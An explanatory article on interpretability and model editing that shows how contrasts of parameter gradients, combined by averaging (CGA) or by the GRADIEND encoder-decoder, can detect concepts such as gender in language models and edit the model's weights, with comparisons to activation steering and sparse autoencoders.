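# Using parameter gradients to detect and edit concepts in language models

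## What is a concept feature, and what is a gradient?

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from the words around them. Given the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ____ could," it will most likely fill the blank with "she". In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) use this sentence to ask what in the model makes "she" likely, and how to change the model to favour "he" instead. They start with the parameter gradient, a list with one number for every adjustable setting in the model. Each number is the rate at which the model's error on a chosen word changes as that setting changes. Researchers combine these lists over many sentences that involve the same concept, here gender, to get a direction in which to adjust the settings. They hope to use this direction both to recognise the concept in a text and to change what the model does with it.

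### How a model fills the gap

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

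The models behind chatbots predict the next token from the preceding ones only, so in the Alice sentence they can use only the words up to "best". A masked language model such as BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap. BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens in a text, replaces most of them with a special mask token, and has the model predict the originals (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Drechsel and Herbold explain their method with a masked blank and adapt it to next-token models by removing everything to the right of the blank.

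A language model learns the link between "Alice" and "she" from its training text, and it learns unwanted links the same way. The textbook's example is "The professor said that he". A model trained on this pattern often enough may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. Drechsel and Herbold build their gender feature from sentences like the Alice example and hope to use it to reduce biases like the one about professors, which can only work if both links share something inside the model.

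### Weights and activations

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. BERT has about 100 million of them. After training, they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they change when a user rewrites the prompt.

Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layout Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Transformers*. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in BERT), and passes through a stack of blocks (12 in BERT, 96 or more in some larger models). Within a block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then a feedforward layer transforms each token's vector separately. Both layers read from the token's running vector and add their output back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. At the blank in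 the Alice sentence, the stream initially contains no information about Alice, so attention layers have to bring it in from the start of the sentence. The final state of the stream determines the scores for "she" and "he".

So we can look for the cause of "she" either in the activations, as a pattern present at the blank in this sentence, or in the weights, which produce such a pattern whenever a woman's name comes first.

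### The loss and its slope

To say how well a model predicted a word, one needs a measure of error. The usual one is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target word:

$$L = -\log p(\text{target})$$

Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" a probability of 0.05. The loss is about 0.11 if the target is "she" and about 3.0 if it is "he". In ordinary training the target is the word that appeared in the text, but a researcher can compute the loss for any word. In this sentence, "she" is the factual target, meaning the word that fits the context, and "he" is the alternative target.

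The gradient is the slope of the loss. For one weight, the slope answers a simple question: if this weight went up by a tiny amount, how fast would the loss rise or fall? The parameter gradient collects the answers for all $n$ weights, for one text and one target word:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_n}\right)$$

Together, the slopes point in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training therefore moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this for many texts.

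The textbook's chapter *Logistic Regression* works through an example with a classifier that estimates the probability that a review is positive. The classifier has three parameters: a weight for the number of positive words, a weight for the number of negative words, and a constant. All three start at zero, so every review gets a probability of 0.5. Suppose a positive review has three positive words and two negative ones. The slope of the loss with respect to each parameter is the error in the probability (0.5 − 1) times that parameter's input, which is 1 for the constant. This gives a gradient of (−1.5, −1.0, −0.5). The slopes are negative, so raising any of the parameters lowers the loss. A step of size 0.1 changes the parameters to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the review's probability rises to about 0.67.

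The weight for negative words also went up, although negative words usually indicate a negative review. It rose because this positive review happened to contain two of them, and the gradient of a single example mixes such coincidences with general patterns. Training on more reviews would correct the mistake. The Alice sentence has the same problem on a far larger scale. Its gradient for "she" includes slopes related to gender, but also slopes related to pronouns in general, to "vision", and to the phrase "as best". Methods for extracting a concept from gradients therefore need many sentences.

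Backpropagation computes the slopes for all of a language model's weights in one pass, working backwards from the loss through the stack of blocks. Each slope describes how the loss responds to small changes in one weight. Adding a large multiple of a gradient to the weights is therefore an extrapolation, and the result has to be checked.

Drechsel and Herbold argue that a gradient might reveal a concept because of how training works. The gradient singles out the weights that contributed to a wrong prediction so that training can correct them. If the right word depends on gender and little else, the gradient should be large at the weights the model uses for gender. They present this as a hypothesis to test.

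### Detecting a concept and changing it

A concept feature consists of a score for how strongly a concept is present and a direction inside the model along which one can change the model. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) tests the score through detection and the direction through intervention. Detection means using the score to distinguish texts that express the concept from texts that do not. Intervention means changing the model along the direction and measuring how its output changes. A gender feature passes the detection test if its score separates "she" contexts from "he" contexts and from contexts without gender. It passes the intervention test if moving the model along its direction makes "he" more probable after "Alice". This pair of tests follows *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods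 for concept detection and steering.

A direction that detects a concept well may not be the right one to push activations along. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why. Suppose there are two activation values. The concept raises the first and doesn't affect the second, but both share the same random fluctuations from text to text. The best detector subtracts the second value from the first, because this cancels the fluctuations and leaves the concept's effect. Pushing along that direction is a poor way to change the model, because it also lowers the second value, which the concept doesn't affect.

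In general, let $\Delta\mu$ be the average activation over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance within each of these two classes of text, which measures how activations vary together when the concept is held fixed. Under standard assumptions, the best linear detector is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, while the classes differ along $\Delta\mu$. These directions are the same if the activations vary independently and by equal amounts within each class, which rarely happens in a real model.

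Another, simpler reason is that some parts of a model respond to its input, while others drive its output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows one feature of each kind, both found by a sparse autoencoder, a method explained later. The first is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately has no recognisable effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The second makes the model write about hair, in fluent sentences if it is amplified moderately. But none of the words on which this feature is most active are among the hair words it promotes, so it would be useless for finding texts about hair. Because a feature can be good at detecting a concept but bad at steering the output, or the reverse, a researcher who needs it to do both has to test each separately.

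### Where to look and where to push

Drechsel and Herbold (2026) distinguish three signals from which a feature can be built. Activation values are the most direct, since they show the model's state as it processes text. Activation gradients are the slopes of the loss with respect to those activations, and they show how the loss would change if the activations at some point in the network changed slightly. Parameter gradients are the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, and they show how the loss would change if the weights changed slightly. In BERT, the activation values at one position after one block consist of 768 numbers, and so does the matching activation gradient. The parameter gradient over all the weights is more than a hundred thousand times as long.

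Activations and gradients also differ in when they reflect the choice of word. In a next-word model, the activations before a pronoun are the same whether "she" or "he" follows, because the preceding text is the same. They differ only once the pronoun has been added to the text, which is too late for an intervention that must act before the model produces the word. Gradients for "she" and "he" differ even when the model has read exactly the same text, because the candidate word enters through the loss. The drawback is that scoring a gradient for detection requires a text, a target word and a backward pass through the model.

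One can intervene on a model's activations or on its weights. Activation steering adds a direction $d$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, and leaves the weights unchanged. A weight edit adds a direction to the weights $\theta$, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha d$. In both cases, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention, and its sign determines whether the concept increases or decreases. Steering needs extra code every time the model runs, but one can adjust it or turn it off at any time. A weight edit is lasting and produces an ordinary model that anyone can save and run without extra code. Activation values and activation gradients give directions for steering, while parameter gradients give directions for weight edits. Comparing steering with activation values to editing with parameter gradients therefore changes both the signal and the place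 of intervention. Activation gradients help separate these two effects because they use the slope of the loss but still steer activations.

### Features named in advance and features named afterwards

So far the researcher has known the concept from the start. The best-known tool for finding features inside language models, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), begins without one. The motive for it is that single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a much longer list $a$ in which nearly all entries are zero. It then rebuilds the original from that list:

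$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative entries to zero. In a common version, training minimises $\|\hat{x}-x\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of $a$ is a feature. Its value can serve as a detection score, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives a direction for steering. These are the two parts of a concept feature, and an SAE learns thousands of such pairs without labels.

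It does not name the features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how features are usually named. Researchers collect texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it is weak, then ask a language model what the first group has in common. The answers range from "Arabic text" to "citations in scientific papers". For a targeted feature, the researcher names the concept first, then uses examples of it to construct the feature.

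SAEs have several drawbacks for someone who already has a concept in mind. As Drechsel and Herbold point out in the GRADIEND paper, an SAE may lack a feature for that concept because its training objective doesn't require one. The concept may also be split across several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on as the SAE grows. They consider this fairly harmless because the pieces remain easy to recognise.

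Absorption, the subject of Chanin and colleagues' paper, is a worse problem. They describe an SAE feature that looks like a detector for words beginning with S and is active on most of them, but not on "short". The SAE has a separate feature for "short", which also encodes the first letter. The penalty on active entries favors this arrangement. Because "short" always begins with S, representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active features, while combining them in the "short" feature takes only one and rebuilds the activation just as well. Chanin and colleagues prove that this arrangement lowers the training loss whenever one concept implies another. A person who inspected only the first feature's strongest examples would never notice that it misses "short".

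Targeting a concept lets the researcher choose how general the feature is. If the examples of "begins with S" include "short", the feature has to account for it. However, the model may not contain any single thing that corresponds to the concept. Another reason Drechsel and Herbold prefer gradients is that SAEs describe activations, usually in one layer at a time, so they offer no direct way to rewrite the weights.

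The drawback of targeting is that somebody must name the concept and supply the examples. Peng and colleagues distinguish concepts that go into an analysis from concepts that come out of it. The question "Does this text mention dogs?" already names its concept, whereas answering "What makes people click on a headline?" requires finding one. An SAE can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for, while a targeted feature can only be used to test a guess. The examples also determine what the concept means in practice. Drechsel and Herbold's gender data consist of sentences in which a first name determines "he" or "she", and they filter out texts where other words reveal the gender. The resulting feature is binary and concerns names and pronouns, and only experiments can show whether it extends further.

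## What does a gradient say about the choice between two words?

To isolate the gender part of the gradient for "she", Drechsel and Herbold compute a second gradient on the Alice sentence, with "he" as the target, and subtract it. They expect the subtraction to remove the changes that both targets share. A short calculation shows exactly what it removes.

### A three-word example

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of three words that handles the Alice sentence badly. It gives "he" a probability of 0.6, "she" 0.3 and "it" 0.1. Researchers call the scores that enter the softmax logits. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's logit is that word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the target:

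| | he | she | it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Slopes with target "she" | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Slopes with target "he" | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The word "it" cancels in the difference because it is equally wrong under both targets. The model's confidence cancels too. If the model had given "she" a probability of 0.98, the slopes with "she" as the target would all have been close to zero, since there would have been almost nothing left to correct, but the difference would still have been (1, −1, 0).

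The same thing happens with a vocabulary of any size. Write $z_k$ for the logit of word $k$. The loss for a target $t$ is

$$L_t = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The last term is the same for every target. If $F$ is the factual target and $A$ the alternative, subtracting one loss from the other leaves only two logits, and taking slopes with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_F - \nabla_\theta L_A = \nabla_\theta\,(z_A - z_F)$$

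The left side is the contrast, and the right side is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. That difference equals $\log(p_A/p_F)$. The equality is exact whatever the model's architecture, because it follows from the definitions of softmax and the loss.

A gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, so adding the contrast to the weights favours the alternative word. In the Alice sentence, adding the "she" gradient minus the "he" gradient makes "he" more likely relative to "she", and subtracting it does the opposite. The sign is easy to get wrong because activations recorded with "she" in the text, minus those recorded with "he", point towards "she".

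When a word has several tokens, Drechsel and Herbold compute the loss on the first token only. If a model splits "Asia" into "Asi" and "a", the contrast uses only "Asi". Two target words that started with the same token would have a contrast of zero.

### Other words still move

The logit gap between "he" and "she" doesn't include the logit of "it", but an edit that separates "he" from "she" may still change the probability of "it" or any other word, because all logits depend on the same weights.

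The model computes a word's logit as the dot product of the final state of the residual stream and a vector belonging to that word. Suppose these vectors have two entries, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, −1). The direction that favours "No" over "Never" is their difference, (0, −1), in which the 2 shared by both negative words cancels. Moving the final state two units in this direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" started at 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, they end at 0.46, 0.02 and 0.52. The change widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also makes "Yes" the most likely answer.

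Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used direct preference optimisation, a training method that widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer. For a single prompt with one-token answers, the method's gradient is a multiple of the contrast. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model in which the final state can move freely, that a word gains more the better its vector aligns with the difference between the two answers' vectors.

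"He" and "she" are also close in meaning, so a wider gap is not enough to show that a gender edit worked. The wanted word must also have become more likely, and Drechsel and Herbold's intervention score measures that word's probability.

### The steepest direction

The contrast from one sentence still depends on that sentence's wording, so the next step is to average over many sentences. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $z_{\text{he}} - z_{\text{she}}$ in sentence $i$. For a sentence about Alice this is the contrast itself. For a sentence about a man the factual word is "he", and the contrast needs its sign reversed. The average $\bar g$ over all sentences is then the gradient of $\Delta$, the average logit gap. For a small change $v$ to the weights,

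$$\Delta(\theta + v) \approx \Delta(\theta) + \bar g \cdot v$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on the last term:

$$\bar g \cdot v \le \|\bar g\|\,\|v\|$$

The two sides are equal only when $v$ points the same way as $\bar g$. So among all small weight changes of a given length, the one along the mean contrast raises the average gap most. Adding the mean contrast to the weights is the same as taking one gradient ascent step on the average gap, with all the sentences in one batch. This also follows from the definitions rather than from experiments.

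By the same reasoning, if the weights move by $\alpha \bar g$, the loss on the word that actually appears in a text changes by about $\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L \cdot \bar g$. Apart from scaling, this product is also the text's detection score when the detector is a mean of parameter gradients. A small edit should therefore change the loss little for a text that scores near zero, at least on the word for which the gradient was computed. Even when the edit improves the average gap, the gap moves the wrong way in any sentence where $g_i \cdot \bar g$ is negative.

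The steepest direction for a change of a given length depends on how length is measured. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) explains that the plain gradient is steepest under ordinary, Euclidean length. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) shows that if the limit applies instead to the largest change in any single weight, every weight should move by the full amount allowed, with only the sign taken from the gradient. With a gradient of (3, 1), the Euclidean rule moves the first weight three times as far as the second, while the other rule moves both equally. Neither rule measures damage to the rest of the model's behaviour, which someone editing the model would most like to limit.

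### Where the approximation fails

The formula for $\Delta$ ignores curvature, which is the change in the slopes as the weights move. Take a tiny network with two weights in sequence, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $ab$. At $a = b = 1$ the gradient is (1, 1). The formula predicts that raising both weights by 0.1 will add 0.2 to the output, and it actually adds 0.21. The formula also predicts that lowering both by 2 will subtract 4, but the output becomes (−1)(−1) = 1, the same as before. A transformer has many layers in sequence, so the prediction for a long step along $\bar g$ can be wrong in the same way. Drechsel and Herbold therefore choose the strength of an edit by trial, from 31 candidates between 0.00001 and 100,000.

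The same change in the logit gap can also have very different effects on probability. If there are only two possible words, adding 1 to the gap raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.98 only to 0.99. The mean contrast gives every sentence equal weight, however confident the model is, so it includes sentences where changing the gap barely affects the probability. It is the steepest direction for the average logit gap, but another direction may raise the average probability more.

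The first-order approximation can still be useful for small steps. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) estimates how a model's activations would move if its weights took one gradient step on a few examples. It keeps the linear term, drops an error that grows with the square of the step size, and adds the predicted movement to the activations without changing the weights. It reached up to 95% steering effectiveness with one-fiftieth as many examples as the best competing method. This supports using the linear term to find steering directions, but it does not show how far one can move the weights themselves.

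### Inside one layer

So far the gradient has been one long list of slopes. Within a layer it has a simple structure. A linear layer multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $\delta$ be the backward signal, the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For one token, the slope for each weight is one entry of $\delta$ times one entry of $x$, an arrangement that mathematicians call an outer product:

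$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top, \qquad \text{for example} \quad \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\-2 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first feedforward matrix in a block of BERT has 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.4 million, but one token's gradient for all of them can be computed from 3,840 numbers.

The gradient matrix for a text of $n$ tokens is a sum of $n$ outer products, so its rank is at most $n$, as Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backward Lens*. They computed gradients for 100 prompts on GPT-2 and Llama 2, and the rank almost always equalled the number of tokens. In the last feedforward layer the rank was 1, because only that layer's output at the final position can still affect the prediction.

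MEND, an early editing method from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), uses this structure. It was designed to correct a single outdated fact, such as the name of the British prime minister, without disturbing unrelated answers. MEND trains small networks to turn the gradient of one correction into a better edit. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, a network that took the whole gradient would need 100 million inputs. MEND's networks instead take $x$ and $\delta$, which total 20,000 numbers, and return a new pair whose outer product is the edit.

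On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 88% of MEND's edits succeeded, compared with 80% for ordinary training on the example. MEND also did less harm to general text prediction, raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.031 instead of 0.125. So a raw gradient from one example can change an answer, but Mitchell and colleagues got better edits by learning how to transform it. Drechsel and Herbold try to clean up the gradient by using contrasts from many examples.

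### Reading the backward signal as words

Katz and colleagues also asked what the backward signal contains. At the top of the model, it is the sum of the words' vectors, each multiplied by its slope. In the three-word example with "she" as the target, the signal is 0.6 times the vector for "he", minus 0.7 times the vector for "she", plus 0.1 times the vector for "it", so only the target has a negative coefficient.

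They read the signal in lower layers with the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final state and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. Because the target's coefficient is negative, the target should rank last. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Obama grew up in" with the target "Paris", and in most layers "Paris" was the lowest-ranked word. In some places it was a related word, such as "Macron". The readings from early layers were harder to explain.

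From this they describe how one gradient step stores an answer in a feedforward layer, which consists of two matrices. The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the layer's input, so that the layer responds differently to similar inputs later. The update to the second matrix shifts the layer's output towards the vector of the target word. They call this "imprint and shift".

As a test, they skipped the backward pass and built an edit to the second matrix directly from the layer's input and the target's vector. On GPT-2 XL, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as well as established editing methods did, but it did worse than the strongest of them on paraphrases and affected more unrelated prompts. So the shortcut can make the model give the target word for the edited prompt without giving it a fact that it uses consistently.

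For a gender contrast, the backward signal at the top of the model is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", ignoring a final normalisation step. This difference is the same in every sentence, even one unrelated to gender. Near the output, the backward signal therefore carries information only about the two pronouns, and information about Alice comes only from the layer's input. Further down, the signal has passed back through layers whose slopes depend on the sentence, so it can reflect more than the two pronouns.

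The Jacobian lens, a newer technique introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, addresses the trouble with early layers by dropping the logit lens's assumption that all layers represent words in the same way. It backpropagates from the final state to an earlier layer and averages the resulting slopes over a thousand prompts to get one direction per token. Subtracting the direction for "she" from the direction for "he" gives something close to an average contrast of activation gradients, except that it comes from ordinary text and includes effects on later words. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are still noisy, and the basic method covers only words that are single tokens.

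### Before and after the word

The outer product also shows why activation values need different treatment. Both gradients in a contrast come from the same text, so every layer receives the same inputs and only the backward signals differ. For a text with tokens $1, \dots, n$, the contrast in one layer is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\delta_t^F - \delta_t^A)\, x_t^\top$$

The only activation values available before the pronoun are the $x_t$, which cancel. Drechsel and Herbold therefore write each pronoun into the text and record the activations there. They take activation gradients one position earlier, where the model predicts the pronoun. So a direction built from activation values comes from a later position than the one where steering has to act.

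Comparing sentences about Alice with sentences about Carl would avoid this, because their activations differ before any pronoun appears. But the names, and perhaps much else, would also differ, so the comparison would no longer control for context.

According to Sharma and Trivedi, a difference between average activations can count as a gradient step if we treat every example as equally relevant to a new text. The objective of that step is to push the activations for the two answers further apart. It has no term for which word the model predicts next, whereas a contrast of gradients concerns only that prediction.

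In Drechsel and Herbold's 2026 comparison, directions built from gradients gave stronger interventions than directions built from activation values. The difference in position alone might explain this, but they could test it only indirectly, with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's features exist independently of any contrast, so they can be selected either at the pronoun or just before it. Selecting them before the pronoun raised the average intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B improved markedly, but Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B did not improve, and the results stayed far below those of the gradient methods. For sparse autoencoders, position therefore accounts for a small part of the gap. The same test is impossible for contrasts of activation values, because there is no contrast to measure before the pronoun.

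## How is one concept feature built from many gradients?

A usable feature combines the contrasts from many sentences. In the GRADIEND paper, Drechsel and Herbold train a small network to do this, and in their 2026 comparison they add simpler alternatives. Much of the direct evidence about these methods comes from their group at the University of Passau.

For gender, the procedure runs as follows:

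1. Choose the classes, here "he" and "she".
2. Collect sentences in which the right word depends on the class.
3. Mask the pronoun or, for a next-word model, cut the text off just before it.
4. Compute two parameter gradients, one for the factual target and one for the alternative target.
5. Subtract the alternative gradient from the factual one to get the contrast.
6. Combine the contrasts from all sentences into one direction.
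7. Try out several strengths and pick the one that changes the pronoun most while general text prediction stays nearly as good as before.
8. Add the direction to the weights at that strength and save the model.

Drechsel and Herbold took their gender sentences from novels, where characters usually appear by first name. They avoided Wikipedia because a model may have learned from other text that a musician called Jackson was a man. Their filters left 83,772 sentences. They inserted 50 female and 50 male names into each and kept only the 27,031 in which BERT predicted the right pronoun for every name. For race and religion they filtered less strictly, taking Wikipedia sentences that contained words from fixed lists, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". Some of the listed words have other meanings ("Christian" can be a first name and "black" a colour), so the contrasts for these features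 contain more noise.

*The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) presents open-source software for the whole procedure. A user supplies a text collection and a list of words for each class, such as "he", "she" and "it" against "they". The software finds and masks suitable texts, learns the direction, tests different strengths and saves the edited model. According to its documentation, the software so far supports only masked and next-word language models, although the method would work for any model with weights and gradients.

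### Averaging the contrasts

The simplest way to combine contrasts is to average them, with the signs reversed for one of the two classes. Drechsel and Herbold write this reversal as an orientation sign $o_i$ on each contrast $D_i$:

$$d_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i D_i, \qquad o_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

If "she" is the positive class, the sign is +1 for sentences about women and −1 for sentences about men. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the contrast is (4, 1) for the Alice sentence and (−4, 3) for the Carl sentence. Their plain average is (0, 2), because the large first entries cancel. Multiplying each contrast by its sign gives (4, 1) and (4, −3), which average to (4, −1). The first entry keeps its full size because it is now the same in both contrasts, while the second entries partly cancel.

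This contrastive mean, taken over parameter gradients, is CGA (Contrastive Gradient Addition). To score a new text, one computes the gradient $g$ for the word that appears in it and takes the cosine of the angle between $g$ and the mean:

$$s(g) = \frac{d_{\text{mean}} \cdot g}{\|d_{\text{mean}}\|\,\|g\|}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the gradient's direction. In the two-weight example, gradients of (2, 0) and (20, 0) both score 0.97. A text therefore doesn't get an extreme score just because the model gave the word a low probability and the gradient was long as a result.

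The same vector serves for the edit, but with the sign reversed: to strengthen "she", one has to subtract $d_{\text{mean}}$ from the weights.

### Squeezing a gradient through one number

GRADIEND, the older method, trains an encoder and a decoder to predict the contrast $D$ from a single gradient $g$. The encoder turns the gradient into one number, $h$, and the decoder turns that number back into a full list of weight changes:

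$$h = \tanh(w_e \cdot g + b_e), \qquad \text{dec}(h) = h\,w_d + b_d$$

Training minimises the squared error $\|D - \text{dec}(h)\|^2$. For a model with $n$ weights, $w_e$, $w_d$ and $b_d$ have $n$ entries each and $b_e$ is a single number, so the encoder and decoder together have $3n+1$ parameters. For BERT, that is more than 300 million.

The decoder's output always lies on the straight line through $b_d$ in the direction of $w_d$, and $h$ sets the position on that line. The contrasts for "she" sentences and "he" sentences point in roughly opposite directions, so the error can be small only if the encoder gives the two classes different values of $h$. The tanh function keeps $h$ between −1 and +1 and is almost flat near both limits. When its inputs are far from zero, sentences in the same class therefore get nearly the same $h$, whatever their wording. In Drechsel and Herbold's experiments,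 most texts from the two classes had values close to −1 or +1. Which class gets which sign is arbitrary, so they set the sign after training.

One can work out what the decoder looks like if the encoder separates the classes perfectly. Suppose $h$ is exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classes are equally large. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the average contrasts of the two classes, without orientation signs. The squared error is smallest when the decoder outputs the average of each class, which gives

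$$w_d = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{2}, \qquad b_d = \frac{m_+ + m_-}{2}$$

In this ideal case, $w_d$ is the contrastive mean, so GRADIEND learns the CGA direction and one extra vector, $b_d$. The extra vector is the average of the contrasts without signs. Adding it to the weights favours the alternative word in both kinds of sentence on average. This weakens the link between name and pronoun without favouring either gender, so $b_d$ is a natural candidate for reducing bias.

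Real training doesn't reach this ideal. Drechsel and Herbold compared $w_d$ with the contrastive mean on five models and eight tasks. The two were clearly more similar than random directions, except on the task of recognising a text's language. They generally agreed less for parameter gradients than for activations, though in a space with so many dimensions even a small cosine is well above what random directions would give.

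GRADIEND has one theoretical advantage over CGA, which is that it uses separate vectors, $w_e$ for the detection score and $w_d$ for the edit. CGA uses the same vector for both, although the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best for editing the model. Having separate vectors helped little in the 2026 comparison, where the trained encoder usually detected concepts less well than the plain average.

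Training can also fail. In some of Drechsel and Herbold's runs, the encoder gave both genders the same extreme value. They report that the first few training steps determine whether this happens, but they don't know why. The flatness of tanh near its limits may contribute, since the slopes there are too small to move the encoder back. When they trained three gender features for BERT with different random seeds, two reached a correlation of about 0.71 between $h$ and the expected labels, and the third reached only 0.08. They therefore train several runs and keep the best. Averaging the gradients instead doesn't require choosing seeds, a learning rate or a number of training steps.

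To edit the model, one picks a value of $h$ by hand, without using the encoder, and adds $\alpha\,\text{dec}(h)$ to the weights. Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of $h$ and $\alpha$ for each model. Many of these combinations nearly duplicate each other, because reversing the signs of both $h$ and $\alpha$ changes the edit only by $2\alpha b_d$.

### Examples with nothing to change

The first GRADIEND features were trained on only the two classes, and most of them still gave unrelated words a value near zero. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, a study of German articles, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) trained for this explicitly. They added sentences with other combinations of grammatical gender and case and used the same word as factual and alternative target, which makes the contrast exactly zero. To reproduce it, the decoder has to output zero, and if $b_d$ is small this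 requires an $h$ near zero. They call this a "do-not-change" constraint. In the 2026 comparison, Drechsel and Herbold use up to 1,000 neutral examples per feature in the same way.

The constraint applies to the encoder and decoder. It doesn't guarantee that an edited model will treat neutral text as before, because the edit is one fixed vector that affects every text the model processes afterwards. In the ideal case above, adding neutral examples with $h = 0$ would leave $w_d$ unchanged and only shrink $b_d$. In a real run, they may still alter $w_d$ by changing what the encoder learns. Adding them to a contrastive mean would be useless, because zeros shorten an average without changing its direction. Whichever method produced the edit, researchers therefore have to test the edited model to see whether it handles other text worse.

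### Which gradient goes into the encoder

The original GRADIEND encoder takes the gradient for the factual target as input. When the model confidently predicts that target, the gradient is close to zero, and the encoder outputs roughly $\tanh(b_e)$ regardless of the sentence's class.

German articles are an extreme case because models usually predict them very confidently, which makes their gradients small. Drechsel and colleagues found training unstable, so they switched the input to the alternative gradient, which is large because the alternative word is usually improbable. The 2026 comparison also uses this input for features that contrast two classes. CGA's cosine score is less affected by small gradients because it ignores gradient length.

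### Two named classes or one

A pairwise feature, such as one for "he" against "she", takes its contexts from both classes, and its score runs from one class to the other. Covering every distinction among $K$ classes takes $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise features. A one-sided feature takes its contexts from a single class, and its alternative targets can come from any other class. It measures the degree to which that single class is present, and $K$ such features are enough. Two classes therefore require one pairwise feature or two one-sided ones, and five classes of English pronoun require ten pairwise features or five one-sided ones.

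One-sided features also cover concepts without a natural opposite, as in five of Drechsel and Herbold's 15 tasks. One is to complete "As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Carl gave a fridge to" with "Maria". "Carl" can serve as the alternative target, but the data contain no sentences in which repeating the first of the two names would be correct.

The contrastive mean needs no adjustment for this, since all orientation signs are +1. The encoder does need one, because all the alternative words now lie outside the class, and an encoder that received only their gradients could output the same number every time. Drechsel and Herbold therefore use each sentence twice in training, once with the alternative gradient and the contrast $D$ as the target, and once with the factual gradient and $-D$ as the target. On the ten tasks that allow both constructions, one-sided features mostly did as well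 as pairwise ones, although GRADIEND's edits were weaker.

### Which weights, and which part of the word

In the GRADIEND paper, Drechsel and Herbold use all weights except those of the prediction head, the part that turns the final state into word scores. They exclude the head so that the edit changes the model itself and not only its last step. In the 2026 comparison, they also exclude the token embeddings, which leaves only the transformer blocks.

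A contrastive mean can also cover one block at a time. Once the gradients for all blocks are available, testing another block takes little extra computation, whereas an encoder and decoder would need a new training run for each block. Drechsel and Herbold therefore let CGA use whichever block, or all blocks together, detected the concept best on validation data. They selected a single block in 91% of cases. GRADIEND always used all blocks, so comparing it with CGA is partly a comparison of the whole network with one block. When they repeated the comparison using all blocks for every method, parameter gradients still gave the strongest interventions and activation values the best detection.

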